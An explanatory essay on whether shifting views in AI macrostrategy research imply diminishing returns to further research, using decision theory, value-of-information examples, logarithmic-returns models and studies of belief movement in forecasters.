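# Does persistent churn in AI strategy mean that further macrostrategy research has diminishing returns?

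## What churn in AI strategy is, and three ways to read it

Macrostrategy research is the study of the largest questions about how artificial intelligence will change the world and which broad efforts would make the outcome better. Researchers ask when AI will become powerful enough to transform economies and governments, whether anyone should try to slow it down, and which dangers will arrive first. Their leading answers have kept changing. A funder who sees this may reasonably wonder whether to pay for more of this research or for direct work, which means carrying out an approach somebody has already chosen, such as technical safety research, policy advocacy or building institutions.

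### The field and its questions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered macrostrategy at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research group he directed from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. Sandberg (2024), in the institute's closing report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that the term "macrostrategy" emerged only in the institute's later years. One early public use is in a talk Bostrom gave in April 2016, which appears in the Bank of England's *One Bank Flagship Seminar by Professor Nick Bostrom* (2016).

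Bostrom defines macrostrategy broadly, as the study of how long-term outcomes for humanity connect to what people do today. The definition does not mention AI, and the institute's researchers also worked on human enhancement, population ethics and the apparent absence of aliens. According to Sandberg, the institute's work assumed that one can study such long-term outcomes with some rigour and that doing so can produce insights relevant to decisions. One of its long-running projects was to find out how far these assumptions were true, so doubt about the value of the research goes back almost to its start.

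AI has since become central to macrostrategy. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a 2026 career guide, says that it is increasingly difficult to do serious work in the field without devoting some attention to AI, and estimates that perhaps only dozens of people do AI-relevant macrostrategy full time. It names the research group Forethought as the clearest current example, alongside the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts, and smaller teams at charities and grantmakers. It adds that a macrostrategy researcher is usually further from policy circles than a governance specialist, has less influence over the technology than a safety researcher inside an AI company, and often cannot check a conclusion against reality.

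Three questions serve as examples. The oldest is when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. In 1997 Bostrom estimated that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. Hardware trends are fairly regular, which helps with such estimates, but the estimates also depend on a guess about how much computation a brain performs, and large improvements in algorithms can make them wrong. Other researchers survey experts instead.

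People also disagree about whether slowing AI down would help or harm, and by how much. The order of the risks is unsettled too. *Which questions can't we punt* (2026), from Forethought, asks whether AI systems might seek power well before they become superintelligent (far more capable than people at nearly everything), whether AI-assisted coups are an early danger, and whether AI-aided biological weapons are a risk in the next few years or later. These questions are connected, since someone who expects transformative AI in three years will rank the risks differently from someone who expects it in thirty.

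### Crucial considerations and sign uncertainty

A crucial consideration is an idea or fact that, if accepted, would reverse or greatly change what one should do. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, gives the example of a hiker who is working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load, and then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The discovery makes the fine adjustments to the load irrelevant.

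Crucial considerations can pile up on a single question and point in opposite directions, and Bostrom calls the result a deliberation ladder. His example is whether to fund nanotechnology. It promises medicine and clean energy, which favors funding it, but it could also produce terrible weapons. Somebody will develop it anyway, though, and it would be better for responsible people to get there first. But they are already ahead, so extra money would only shorten the time to prepare. On the other hand, nobody prepares seriously until a big project is under way, and a project started early would take longer, so starting at once would allow more serious preparation. Yet superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology but not vice versa, so it would be better for nanotechnology to come later. Finally, open opposition would make enemies among scientists whose cooperation a small group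 needs. Bostrom saw no reason to think there were no further considerations.

The sign changes at each rung. Bostrom uses "sign" for whether one wants more or less of a thing, and "leverage" for the size of the effect one could have. Sign uncertainty is not knowing whether an action helps or harms on balance. A town that repairs a bridge may misjudge the benefit by half, but it seldom has reason to doubt that the repair helps.

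People disagree about whether to slow AI. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligence as almost certain doom, want governments to enforce a worldwide ban. Bostrom (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arguing that on many assumptions it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

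The arithmetic behind Bostrom's paper shows where the sign comes from. He counts only the interests of people now alive, who on average have about 40 years left. If superintelligence brought medicine that held everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone. Launching now, compared with never launching, raises life expectancy when

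(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If the medicine added only 20 years, the condition would become (1 − x) · 60 > 40, and x would have to be below about 33 percent. So at a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, launching beats abstaining on the 1,400-year assumption and loses on the 60-year one.

Because waiting could make a launch safer, Bostrom also asks how long a delay is worthwhile. The longest delays are justified when safety research lowers the risk at a moderate rate, since a short wait is enough if progress is very fast and waiting helps little if it is very slow. When future generations are counted, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the chance of extinction. A badly run pause could also do more harm than good. Whether slowing AI down is good or bad therefore depends on a medical forecast, an unknown rate of safety progress, the competence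 of whoever runs the pause, and a moral choice about whose lives count.

### What the word churn covers

Churn is repeated change in a field's leading answers or recommendations without lasting agreement. In a May 2026 post listed on the *Macrostrategy* index page of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Michelle Hutchinson asks why longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, focus so much less on human extinction than they used to. Such a shift can happen in at least four ways, which have different implications for research.

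Individuals may have changed their minds, and some well-known researchers have publicly reversed themselves. Most people picture this when they hear that a field keeps revising its views.

The field's membership may also have changed without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 30 of a field's 40 researchers favour slowing AI, and then 30 newcomers arrive, of whom only 5 do. Support falls from 75 percent to 50 percent. In a field of a few dozen people, the opening or closure of one organisation could cause a shift like this.

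Or recommendations may flip while beliefs barely move. Imagine a pause that would do 100 units of good if it helps and 100 units of harm if it backfires. Someone who thinks it has a 52 percent chance of helping should favour it, since its expected value is plus 4. If they lower that estimate to 48 percent, the expected value becomes minus 4 and the advice reverses. This looks dramatic from outside, but their estimate moved only four percentage points and both recommendations were close calls. Bostrom warned in 2014 that a new argument should usually shift one's estimates less than it seems to at first, because further crucial considerations keep turning up.

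The remaining possibility is that the question changed. In 2014 Bostrom considered the whole long-run future and judged that AI should come a little more slowly than it would by default. His 2026 paper considers existing people and leaves future generations for later work. A person could consistently accept both conclusions, but someone tallying published recommendations would record a reversal.

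### The inference under test

The argument from churn to diminishing returns runs like this:

1. The leading answers in AI strategy keep changing.
2. So research does not settle them.
3. So the next dollar of research is worth little, and would do more good in direct work.

The step from 1 to 2 needs the churn to consist of people reversing themselves on a fixed question. Turnover in membership, close calls and altered questions all produce changing answers, and none of them shows that the research on any given question failed. The step also treats settling a question as the only useful result. Research that narrowed the arrival of transformative AI from "some time in the next fifty years" to "probably within ten" would leave the date open and still change what a sensible funder does. (Decision theorists have a measure for this, the value of information: how much better a decision is expected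 to turn out if one learns something before making it.)

The step from 2 to 3 has a different fault, which is that it goes from a fact about average returns to a conclusion about marginal returns. The average return is everything the spending has achieved so far, divided by the amount spent. The marginal return is what the next unit of money or labour adds. Returns are diminishing when each extra unit adds less than the one before it.

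Marginal returns can be lower or higher than average returns. Suppose the first million dollars spent on a question improves decisions by 10 units, the second by 4 and the third by 1. The average is 5, but a fourth million will probably add less than 1. Now suppose instead that the three million dollars achieved nothing because the AI systems under discussion did not exist yet, and that somebody then builds them. The average is zero, but the next million could add a great deal. A long record of unsettled answers is evidence about average returns, but it is evidence about marginal returns only if the next dollar will buy the same sort of research, under the same conditions, as the earlier ones did.

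People who defend the field can make the same mistake in the other direction. 80,000 Hours cites the field's track record, noting that researchers looking for neglected issues were early to ask whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, a subject now on the agenda at the AI company Anthropic. This is also evidence about average returns, and the easiest discoveries may be gone. 80,000 Hours also says that only dozens of people do this work, so extra effort could achieve a lot. That argument does concern marginal returns, but a small headcount is weak evidence that they are high if nobody can yet answer the questions.

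*Which questions can't we punt* is pessimistic about the value of additional strategy research for a reason unrelated to churn. It argues that AI systems will at some point supply far more strategy research than people can now, so the research people add today could be worth orders of magnitude less unless it informs decisions that come before that point or speeds up the AI help. Forethought's researchers place that point at about 100 times today's capacity for strategy research, and their eyeballed guess is that it is five years away, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15. They still want strategy research to continue, but concentrated on choices that cannot wait.

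Even a sound estimate that the next dollar of research adds little would not complete the argument. One would also have to show that the same dollar would add more in direct work, and that amount could be negative where it is uncertain whether direct work helps or harms.

### Three readings

On the **saturation reading**, churn persists because further thinking adds little. *Which questions can't we punt* describes, and rejects, an optimistic version in which people basically know what to do and only the details of implementation remain. In the pessimistic version, the good arguments have all been made but don't settle the matter, and apparent movement in the debate is just people weighing the same arguments differently from year to year.

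On the **learning reading**, churn persists because the field keeps absorbing good new evidence and arguments. In 2014, Bostrom gave a similar account as one explanation of why the practical advice kept switching. He suggested that researchers had recently found new tools for exploring these questions and were still making discoveries with them.

On the **missing-facts reading**, churn persists because the key questions depend on facts that nobody can observe yet. Another of Bostrom's 2014 explanations is that billions of people have tried to live good ordinary lives and have had plenty of feedback, but nobody has steered a civilisation through the arrival of superintelligence. 80,000 Hours also concedes that the AI systems and political dynamics that researchers theorise about often do not exist.

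All three readings predict churn, so the bare fact of churn cannot choose between them. They differ in what else one should see.

| Reading | What sets off a change of view | How disagreement behaves | What more research does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | A new framing or new colleagues; the arguments are old | Views swing back and forth, and discarded positions return | Essays multiply, but forecasts get no more accurate and decisions stay the same |
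| Learning | A particular argument or finding that people can name | People who began far apart move the same way, and discarded positions mostly stay discarded | Later views do better than earlier ones on questions that time has answered |
| Missing facts | An event, such as a new AI model or a new law | People agree on what follows if a fact holds, and disagree on whether it will | Little until the fact comes in, after which answers settle quickly |

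Some of these signs overlap. If a surprising new AI model appears and researchers revise their dates, that fits both the learning reading and the missing-facts reading. Telling them apart requires knowing whether earlier research helped people interpret the surprise, or whether anyone reading the news would have made the same revision. Saturation and missing facts are also hard to separate in a quiet year, because another essay changes nobody's mind on either reading. They are easier to tell apart when new facts arrive, because on the saturation reading the arguments continue anyway.

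Different questions may fit different readings. We will eventually learn when transformative AI arrives, whatever researchers do in the meantime. But whether a pause should be judged by its effects on people now alive or on everyone who might ever live is a moral question that no future observation will answer. Bostrom listed trouble in understanding the goal itself as a separate source of crucial considerations. If such moral disputes drive much of the churn, waiting for better facts won't resolve them.

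## What decision theory says about the value of further research

Decision theorists calculate the value of information by comparing the choice a person would make today with the choice they would make after seeing the results of the research. Research that could not change anyone's choice has no value on this measure. A funder can therefore ask what the next dollar of strategy research would add, instead of guessing from how unsettled the field looks.

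### Perfect and imperfect information

The standard formulas go back to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a book that developed statistical tools for business decisions. Let a be an action, θ the true state of the world, and u(a, θ) how good the outcome is if one takes action a and the state is θ. E means the average over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, and max_a means "choose the action that makes this as large as possible". The expected value of perfect information is

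EVPI = E[ max_a u(a, θ) ] − max_a E[ u(a, θ) ].

In the first term the person learns θ and then chooses. In the second the person chooses first and finds out afterwards. A real study is less than perfect, so let s be its result. The expected value of imperfect information, often called sample information, is

EVSI = E_s[ max_a E[ u(a, θ) | s ] ] − max_a E[ u(a, θ) ].

Here E_s averages over the study's possible results, and the bar before s means that the person has revised the probabilities of θ given that result.

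Raiffa and Schlaifer measured the value of information as the gain in utility it brings. Later in the 1960s, Ronald Howard measured it as the most one should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* warns that the choice of measure matters when people care about risk. The two measures agree for someone who maximises the average outcome, as the funder does in the example that follows.

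In the earlier example, a pause in AI development does 100 units of good if it helps and 100 units of harm if it backfires. The funder thinks it will help with probability 0.6, and doing nothing gives 0. Acting now is worth 0.6 · 100 − 0.4 · 100 = 20. If the funder could first learn for certain whether the pause would help, they would act only if it would, which is worth 0.6 · 100 + 0.4 · 0 = 60. Perfect information therefore adds 40. Linköping University's *The value of information* explains that the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) equals the expected loss from the best action available today. Here that loss is 0.4 · 100, which is also 40.

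Suppose the funder can commission a study that gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. A favourable result raises the probability that the pause helps to about 0.78, and the funder acts. An unfavourable one lowers it to about 0.39, and the funder abstains. Following the study's result is worth 0.6 · 0.7 · 100 − 0.4 · 0.3 · 100 = 30, so the study adds 10.

A study that is right 60 percent of the time adds no value. After an unfavourable result, help and harm are equally likely, so abstaining is no better than acting. A weaker study also adds nothing, because the funder would act whatever the result. A study with accuracy q above 0.6 adds 100 · (q − 0.6), up to 40 when q is 1.

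All the value in this example comes from avoiding harm. If the pause would do either 150 units of good or 50, perfect information would be worth nothing to a funder choosing between the pause and doing nothing, since the funder would act either way. That is the position of the town with the bridge. Sign uncertainty makes direct work risky, and it also gives research something to do. (With several projects competing for the same money, research on the size of the benefit matters too, because it can change which project wins.)

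EVPI also gives only an upper bound on the value of a study. A question can matter enormously and still not be worth studying if no available study would be right often enough to change anyone's decision.

### Why returns can rise before they fall

Strategy research usually comes as a series of essays, each a little better than a guess, rather than as one good study. Suppose each essay is right 55 percent of the time and their errors are independent.

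One unfavourable result lowers the probability that the pause helps from 0.6 to about 0.55, and a second lowers it to 0.501. That is still just above one half, so the funder would go ahead anyway, and the first two studies add nothing on their own. A third unfavourable result lowers the probability to about 0.45, and the funder abstains. All three results are unfavourable about 12 percent of the time, and the gain from abstaining, averaged over all cases, is about 1.2.

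| Studies done | Total value added | Average value of each study since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 51 | about 17 | 0.3 |
| 101 | about 25 | 0.15 |

Someone who stopped after two studies would conclude from the record that research on this question was useless. Each study was more likely than not to move the funder's estimate in the right direction, but the benefit would have come only with the third. Later gains are also uneven, since the fourth study adds only about 0.01, because a split result leaves the funder acting, and the fifth adds about 1.2 again. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* describes the same pattern in general, with a kink in the value of information wherever the chosen action changes.

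In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If more information is eventually worth something, its marginal value must therefore rise over some range. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains why this happens when someone chooses among a few options. Each option is best over a whole range of beliefs, and information that leaves a person's beliefs within that range doesn't change their choice, so it has no value.

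The result holds even when the choice is not all-or-nothing. Suppose a funder is deciding what share of a budget to give to a cause. The right share is either all or none, the two are equally likely, and the loss is the square of the distance from the right share. A study that is right 60 percent of the time is then worth four times as much as one that is right 55 percent of the time, although its accuracy is only twice as far above chance. A weak study changes the plan only slightly, and a slight change gains almost nothing because the old plan was already the best available before the study.

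In *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, Chade and Schlee (2001, published in a journal in 2002) group the conditions for this result into two kinds. The person's best action must be settled before any information arrives and must change smoothly as beliefs change. The information must also build up gradually from nothing. They conclude that these conditions are strong, but that a stretch of rising returns is hard to rule out in any fairly general model. If even the first bit of information costs something, measuring research in pages or dollars instead of hours cannot remove that stretch.

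Both conditions can fail in strategy research. The first fails when the funder starts out undecided. If the pause were as likely to help as to harm, the first 55 percent study would be worth 5, because its result would decide the funder's choice. The same study was worth nothing when the funder started at 0.6. Weak evidence is therefore worth most in close decisions, which also produce some of the most visible flips in advice.

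The second condition fails when a little research occasionally reveals the whole answer. In one of Chade and Schlee's examples, a signal can appear only if a particular state is true, so seeing it settles the question. More effort makes the signal more likely, and returns are positive from the start. Suppose that if the pause would backfire, a project has a 5 percent chance of proving it, and that the project otherwise finds nothing. That project is worth 0.4 · 0.05 · 100 = 2. A similar project that could only prove that the pause helps is worth nothing, since the funder would act anyway. So a funder with a firm leaning gets the most from paying people to look for decisive reasons against it.

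Whitmeyer measures the amount of information by how far, on average, it moves beliefs from where they began. In his main theorem, marginal returns are positive from the start and never rise if the decision-maker always picks the study that best serves the decision. If the decision-maker always gets the least useful study with a given amount of information, the first units of information are worthless for almost every starting belief. Research with no particular decision in view probably falls between these two cases.

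Counting independent observations, as the table does, doesn't settle the shape of returns either. Chade and Schlee discuss several models in which each observation is a noisy measurement and returns fall from the first observation. They also construct a case in which returns to further observations never stop rising. Other economists have shown that returns must eventually fall under fairly general conditions, but this may happen only after many observations.

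This result depends heavily on the assumption that the studies are independent. Strategy researchers read each other's work, share informants and often start from the same few arguments. If three essays all rest on one argument, they count as one study, and in the example one study of that quality adds nothing.

### Logarithmic returns

Funders usually assume a simpler returns curve, with no flat stretch at the beginning. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as tending to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of total spending adds the same amount of value, so going from $10 million to $20 million does as much good as going from $1 million to $2 million.

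The argument for this comes from Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, and from companion essays that the Future of Humanity Institute published. He starts with a single problem whose difficulty is unknown even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor. The problem has a threshold D, and spending D solves it completely while spending less does nothing. Somebody who is truly ignorant of the scale should think each doubling of effort about equally likely to reach the threshold, at least between some lowest plausible cost x and some highest plausible cost y. The chance of success by the time one has spent z is then

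log(z/x) / log(y/x).

If x is $1 million and y is $1 billion, the chance of success is one third after spending $10 million and two thirds after $100 million, and each doubling of spending adds about 10 percentage points.

Cotton-Barratt also calculates that if z dollars have been spent on a problem without success, the chance that the next dollar solves it is 1/(z · (ln y − ln z)), where ln is the natural logarithm. With the same figures, the next million dollars has about a 10 percent chance of success after one million has been spent, 2 percent after ten million, and 0.4 percent after a hundred million. Returns do diminish, and a problem remaining unsolved is one reason to expect less from the next dollar, but how much less depends on how much people have already spent. If only a handful of people have worked on a question for twenty years, the returns to further work may still be close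 to their highest.

The calculation assumes that the problem has a solution, and Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems are impossible. Suppose a funder gives a question even odds of being answerable. After $100 million without success, the probability that it is answerable drops to one quarter, and the chance that the next million succeeds falls from 0.4 percent to about 0.1 percent. For strategy questions, "impossible" might only mean impossible for now, which is the missing-facts reading.

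Cotton-Barratt makes a second argument, about whole fields. Suppose a field contains many separate problems, their difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, and harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones. If researchers take the easiest first, problems ten times harder take ten times the resources and yield the same total benefit. He gets roughly the same curve if researchers know exactly which problems offer the best return on effort. If they spread their effort evenly over all the problems, returns fall somewhat more slowly. In his example with 100 problems, doubling the resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 cuts the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, compared with a factor of 2 under the logarithmic rule.

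The evidence for logarithmic returns is suggestive. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt adds that approvals of new drugs in the United States show the same pattern, though he isn't sure that a shortage of easy discoveries is the whole cause. He also expects the rule to break down at the start of a field, where returns may be higher, and at the end, where they may be lower. In one count of leading contributors to scientific fields, a logarithm fit the mature fields and a square root fit the young ones. With a square root, quadrupling the effort doubles the output, so returns fall much more slowly than with a logarithm.

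Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve seems to fit some parts of macrostrategy better than others. He excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than the next, and crucial considerations look like discoveries of that kind. His curve also measures problems solved, and solving a problem is worth something to a funder only if it changes a choice. The logarithm therefore seems most plausible for the many medium-sized questions around AI strategy, such as which incidents companies should report or which risks to prepare for this year, where different people face different decisions and some of them are always close to changing their choice. For a single large question on which funders already lean one way and evidence arrives in weak pieces, the curve is more likely to start flat and then rise. If a search might turn up a decisive argument, returns are highest at the start and then fall.

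If returns are logarithmic, a funder can sensibly spread small grants across many questions. If returns start flat, a few small grants on one question may produce nothing of value, so the funder should either pay for enough work to reach the point where the decision could change or leave the question alone. In economics, Chade and Schlee note that people facing this second kind of curve don't buy information in small quantities and tend to specialise in producing it.

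### What an unsettled question implies

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) models a person who divides effort between thinking up new approaches and pursuing existing ones. Failure could mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard. The three readings of churn involve the same ambiguity, and they differ in how good the next study would be. The 0.6/0.4 example gives a rough estimate of that study's value under each reading.

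| Reading | What the next study is like | What it adds in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | It goes over old arguments, so it repeats earlier results or barely beats a coin toss | 0 |
| Learning | It is independent of earlier work and right about 70 percent of the time | 10, and 4.2 for a second one like it |
| Missing facts | It cannot beat a coin toss until the fact appears | 0 now, and up to 40 once the fact is in |

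The accuracy figures are illustrative, but the ordering doesn't depend on them. When a question is unsettled, the next study could be worth nothing or half as much as acting now.

The zero in the missing-facts row can mislead if the decision can wait, because waiting is then also a strategy. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* state a theorem that postponing a decision is strictly better when one can do so without losing anything and see evidence that might change the decision. In the example, waiting for the fact and then choosing is worth 60, against 20 for acting at once. Waiting usually has drawbacks, though. If delay halved the good the pause could do, waiting would be worth 0.6 · 50 = 30, which is still more than 20. Acting at once would be better if delay cut the benefit to less than a third of its original size.

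Research done before evidence arrives can also help people interpret it correctly. Suppose an unprepared funder would interpret the evidence correctly 70 percent of the time and a prepared one 90 percent. Preparation then cuts the chance of a mistake from 30 percent to 10, a gain of 20 percentage points, even though the research settled nothing at the time. That gain matters only if the decision is still open when the evidence arrives.

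### Possibilities nobody has listed

All these calculations start from a list of possible states and a probability for each. A crucial consideration is, almost by definition, something the list left out. If the largest questions depend on such considerations, the figure of 0.6 may mean very little.

In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two versions of the worry. Simple cluelessness is our ignorance of the vast, unforeseeable effects of any ordinary act, such as which people are born centuries from now. She regards it as harmless because we have no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones, so we can treat them as cancelling out. Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. She thinks it is especially pressing for effective altruists, who choose causes by their expected consequences. *The Cluelessness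 Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she supposed.

Complex cluelessness may leave the funder able to say only that the pause has a probability between 0.45 and 0.7 of helping. Acting now is then worth somewhere between −10 and +40, so the funder can't tell whether to act. Across that same range, perfect information is worth between 30 and 50, and a study that is right 70 percent of the time is worth between 0 and 20. Vague probabilities therefore weaken the case for direct work more than the case for research.

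DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people who weigh all consequences impartially cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter, and cannot trust their intuitions to account for them precisely. He replaces ordinary expected value with a version that includes these unknown possibilities, and concludes that it cannot rank strategies. For example, if "something not on the list" has a 20 percent chance of happening and its effect could lie anywhere from −300 to +300, the value of the pause becomes 0.8 · 20 = 16 plus one fifth of that unknown effect, for a total anywhere from −44 to +76.

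This objection also applies to research. If the unlisted effect were equally likely to be +300 or −300, perfect information would be worth 62, more than the original 40, and searching for missing considerations would look very worthwhile. But DiGiovanni would deny that anyone is justified in assigning equal probabilities. Publishing strategy research also has unlisted effects, since other people read it and may react badly. The rule that free information never hurts holds for one person deciding alone, so it may not apply here.

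DiGiovanni's critics have several replies. *A case for ignoring unawareness* gives a pragmatic one. If his argument is right, nobody has good reason to prefer any action to any other, so one loses nothing by assuming that it is wrong. The post also reports the answer DiGiovanni had already given, that people have other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, which should decide if consequences give no guidance. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* responds to his summary of the debate in *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026). It addresses his claim that choosing an action means expecting a better-informed evaluator to prefer it. The post argues that one can sometimes predict that evaluator's verdict without listing the consequences, much as a patient who doesn't know the chemistry can predict that a specialist will advise against a drug.

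The indirect reply is more useful to a funder because it depends on evidence. It works where there is a track record linking the signs people can see now to the verdicts better-informed people reach later, and for the largest questions about AI that record is short. The pragmatic reply helps somebody who must act, but it doesn't show how to divide a budget. Neither reply makes the 0.6 precise again, but that precision isn't needed if the funder only wants to compare how much the missing possibilities weaken the case for each of two uses of money. The argument that nobody can tell whether a pause helps is no reason to move money from research to the pause.

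DiGiovanni counts past discoveries of sign-flipping considerations as a reason for distrust, since a field that keeps finding them has probably not found them all. The history of churn also gives a rough rate of discovery. If such considerations turned up at random, about once every five years, the chance of finding at least one in the next five would be roughly 63 percent, and a funder could allow for that. But this estimate could be wrong if it relies on a count of reversals, because some reversals are just people changing their minds for no good reason.

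## How to tell learning from noise when beliefs keep changing

A reversal can come from a good argument or from a passing mood, and a list of published positions doesn't show which. If people state their views as probabilities, an outsider can check whether those views have changed more than learning would explain, even without knowing which arguments were good.

The check compares belief movement with uncertainty reduction. Belief movement is the sum of squared changes in a stated probability over time, so going from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.4 gives 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Uncertainty about a yes/no question is p(1 − p), where p is the stated probability. It is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and zero when p is 0 or 1. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in p(1 − p) between the first and last stated probability.

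The economists Augenblick and Rabin showed in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (working paper 2019, journal article 2021) that belief movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average for a rational updater, meaning someone who revises a probability by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. If such a person keeps changing their mind, they should also be getting surer by a matching amount.

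### Why the two quantities match

Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's. Movement is (q − p)², and uncertainty reduction is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Subtracting one from the other and simplifying gives

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

Only q is unknown today. A rational updater's expected value of q must equal p, because someone who expected tomorrow's evidence to leave them at 0.7 on average should already be at 0.7. So p − q is zero on average, and so is the whole right-hand side. The same is true of every later step, and therefore of the total, whatever kind of evidence arrives and however quickly.

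Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a person who watches two fair coin tosses and states the probability that both will land heads. It starts at 1/4. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0 and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, it rises to 1/2, and the second coin then takes it to 1 or 0, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Both cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16. The starting uncertainty is 1/4 · 3/4, which is also 3/16, and the two tosses remove all of it. No single run has a movement of exactly 3/16, so the person always moves more or less than the average, even without making a mistake.

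Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that a rational person can sometimes predict which way their view will probably shift. Someone who is 99 percent sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect to become surer. The average change is still zero, because the 1 percent chance of dropping to zero balances the 99 percent chance of a small rise.

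Another of his examples, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, is closer to AI. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10 percent chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill them, so they have an 8 percent chance of dying. On the way, they will see a sign if there is no waterfall. They will probably see no sign, which will raise their estimate to 10 percent. The expected movement is 0.8 · 0.02² + 0.2 · 0.08² = 0.0016, and uncertainty also falls by 0.0016 on average. Likewise, somebody who thinks powerful AI will probably arrive and will probably be safe can rationally become more worried for years, as evidence that it isn't coming fails to appear.

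A probability should never have more than a 1/x chance of rising x-fold, which limits how much more worried people can expect to become. Carlsmith broke this rule. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it, though he should have thought such a rise less than 50 percent likely. He had given a 65 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then, so his 5 percent implied a risk of only about 8 percent if it did. On reflection, he expected to be much more scared than that once such AI existed. He suspects his first estimate was simply wrong, and he thinks it is better to say "oops" than to protect one's consistency.

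A correction like his counts as excess movement even if the new estimate is better. A field that treated low movement as a sign of quality would therefore give its members a reason not to correct their mistakes.

### How much real forecasters move

Augenblick and Rabin applied their measure to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could update their probabilities as often as they liked. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20 percent more than their uncertainty fell. Careless reporting is an unlikely explanation, because producing that excess would take a random error of about 13 percentage points in stated probabilities near one half. Individuals' excess movement was also fairly consistent over time. Among those who forecast more than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

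Betting markets did better. On Betfair, a large British betting exchange, the odds during nearly 300,000 sports events moved too much by less than 5 percent, and by only about 1 percent after the economists removed very small trades. The economists suggest that pooling many people's beliefs may dampen the excess movement in individual beliefs.

Based on these results, AI strategists whose beliefs moved 20 percent too much would be doing about as well as motivated volunteers do on questions with clear answers.

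Overreacting to new evidence and underweighting what one already knew are common errors that make beliefs move too much. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who received 20 signals, each right 75 percent of the time. Those who gave their earlier beliefs 95 percent of the proper weight moved 14 percent too much, and those who gave them 75 percent moved nearly two and a half times as much as they should have. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people may only be able to hold some of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on which considerations are salient that day. Such people could change their view on slowing AI every year without encountering any new arguments.

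Whether people overreact or underreact to evidence depends on how strong it is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about a question with two equally likely answers. People changed their beliefs too much when a signal was right less than about 64 percent of the time, and too little when it was more reliable. They treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were.

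The 55 percent essays in the earlier decision-theory example fall in the range where people overreact, and the 70 percent study falls in the range where they underreact. The experiment's fitted curve implies that readers would treat a 55 percent essay as if it were right about 56.5 percent of the time. The error is small, but a strategist who reads dozens of essays repeats it with each one. When participants could buy signals, they also bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. If grantmakers behave the same way, they will fund too many essays and too few decisive studies.

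The economists found the same pattern outside the laboratory, in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far away and too little when it was close. Most questions in AI strategy are still far from an answer, so even careful people are likely to change their beliefs somewhat too much.

### One strategist's record

Suppose a strategist's probability that slowing AI helps is 0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5 in five successive years. Movement, the sum of the squared yearly changes, is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.50. Uncertainty, p(1 − p), rises from 0.21 to 0.25, so after four changes of mind the strategist is less sure than at the start.

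A rational updater could produce this much movement, though it looks damning. If somebody eventually settled the question, a rational updater who started at 0.3 would move 0.21 in total on average. Movement is never negative, so if it reached 0.50 more than 42 percent of the time, the average would be above 0.42 · 0.50 = 0.21. The chance of moving this much is therefore at most 42 percent. Using this bound, ruling out a rational updater at the usual 5 percent level would require a movement of 4.2.

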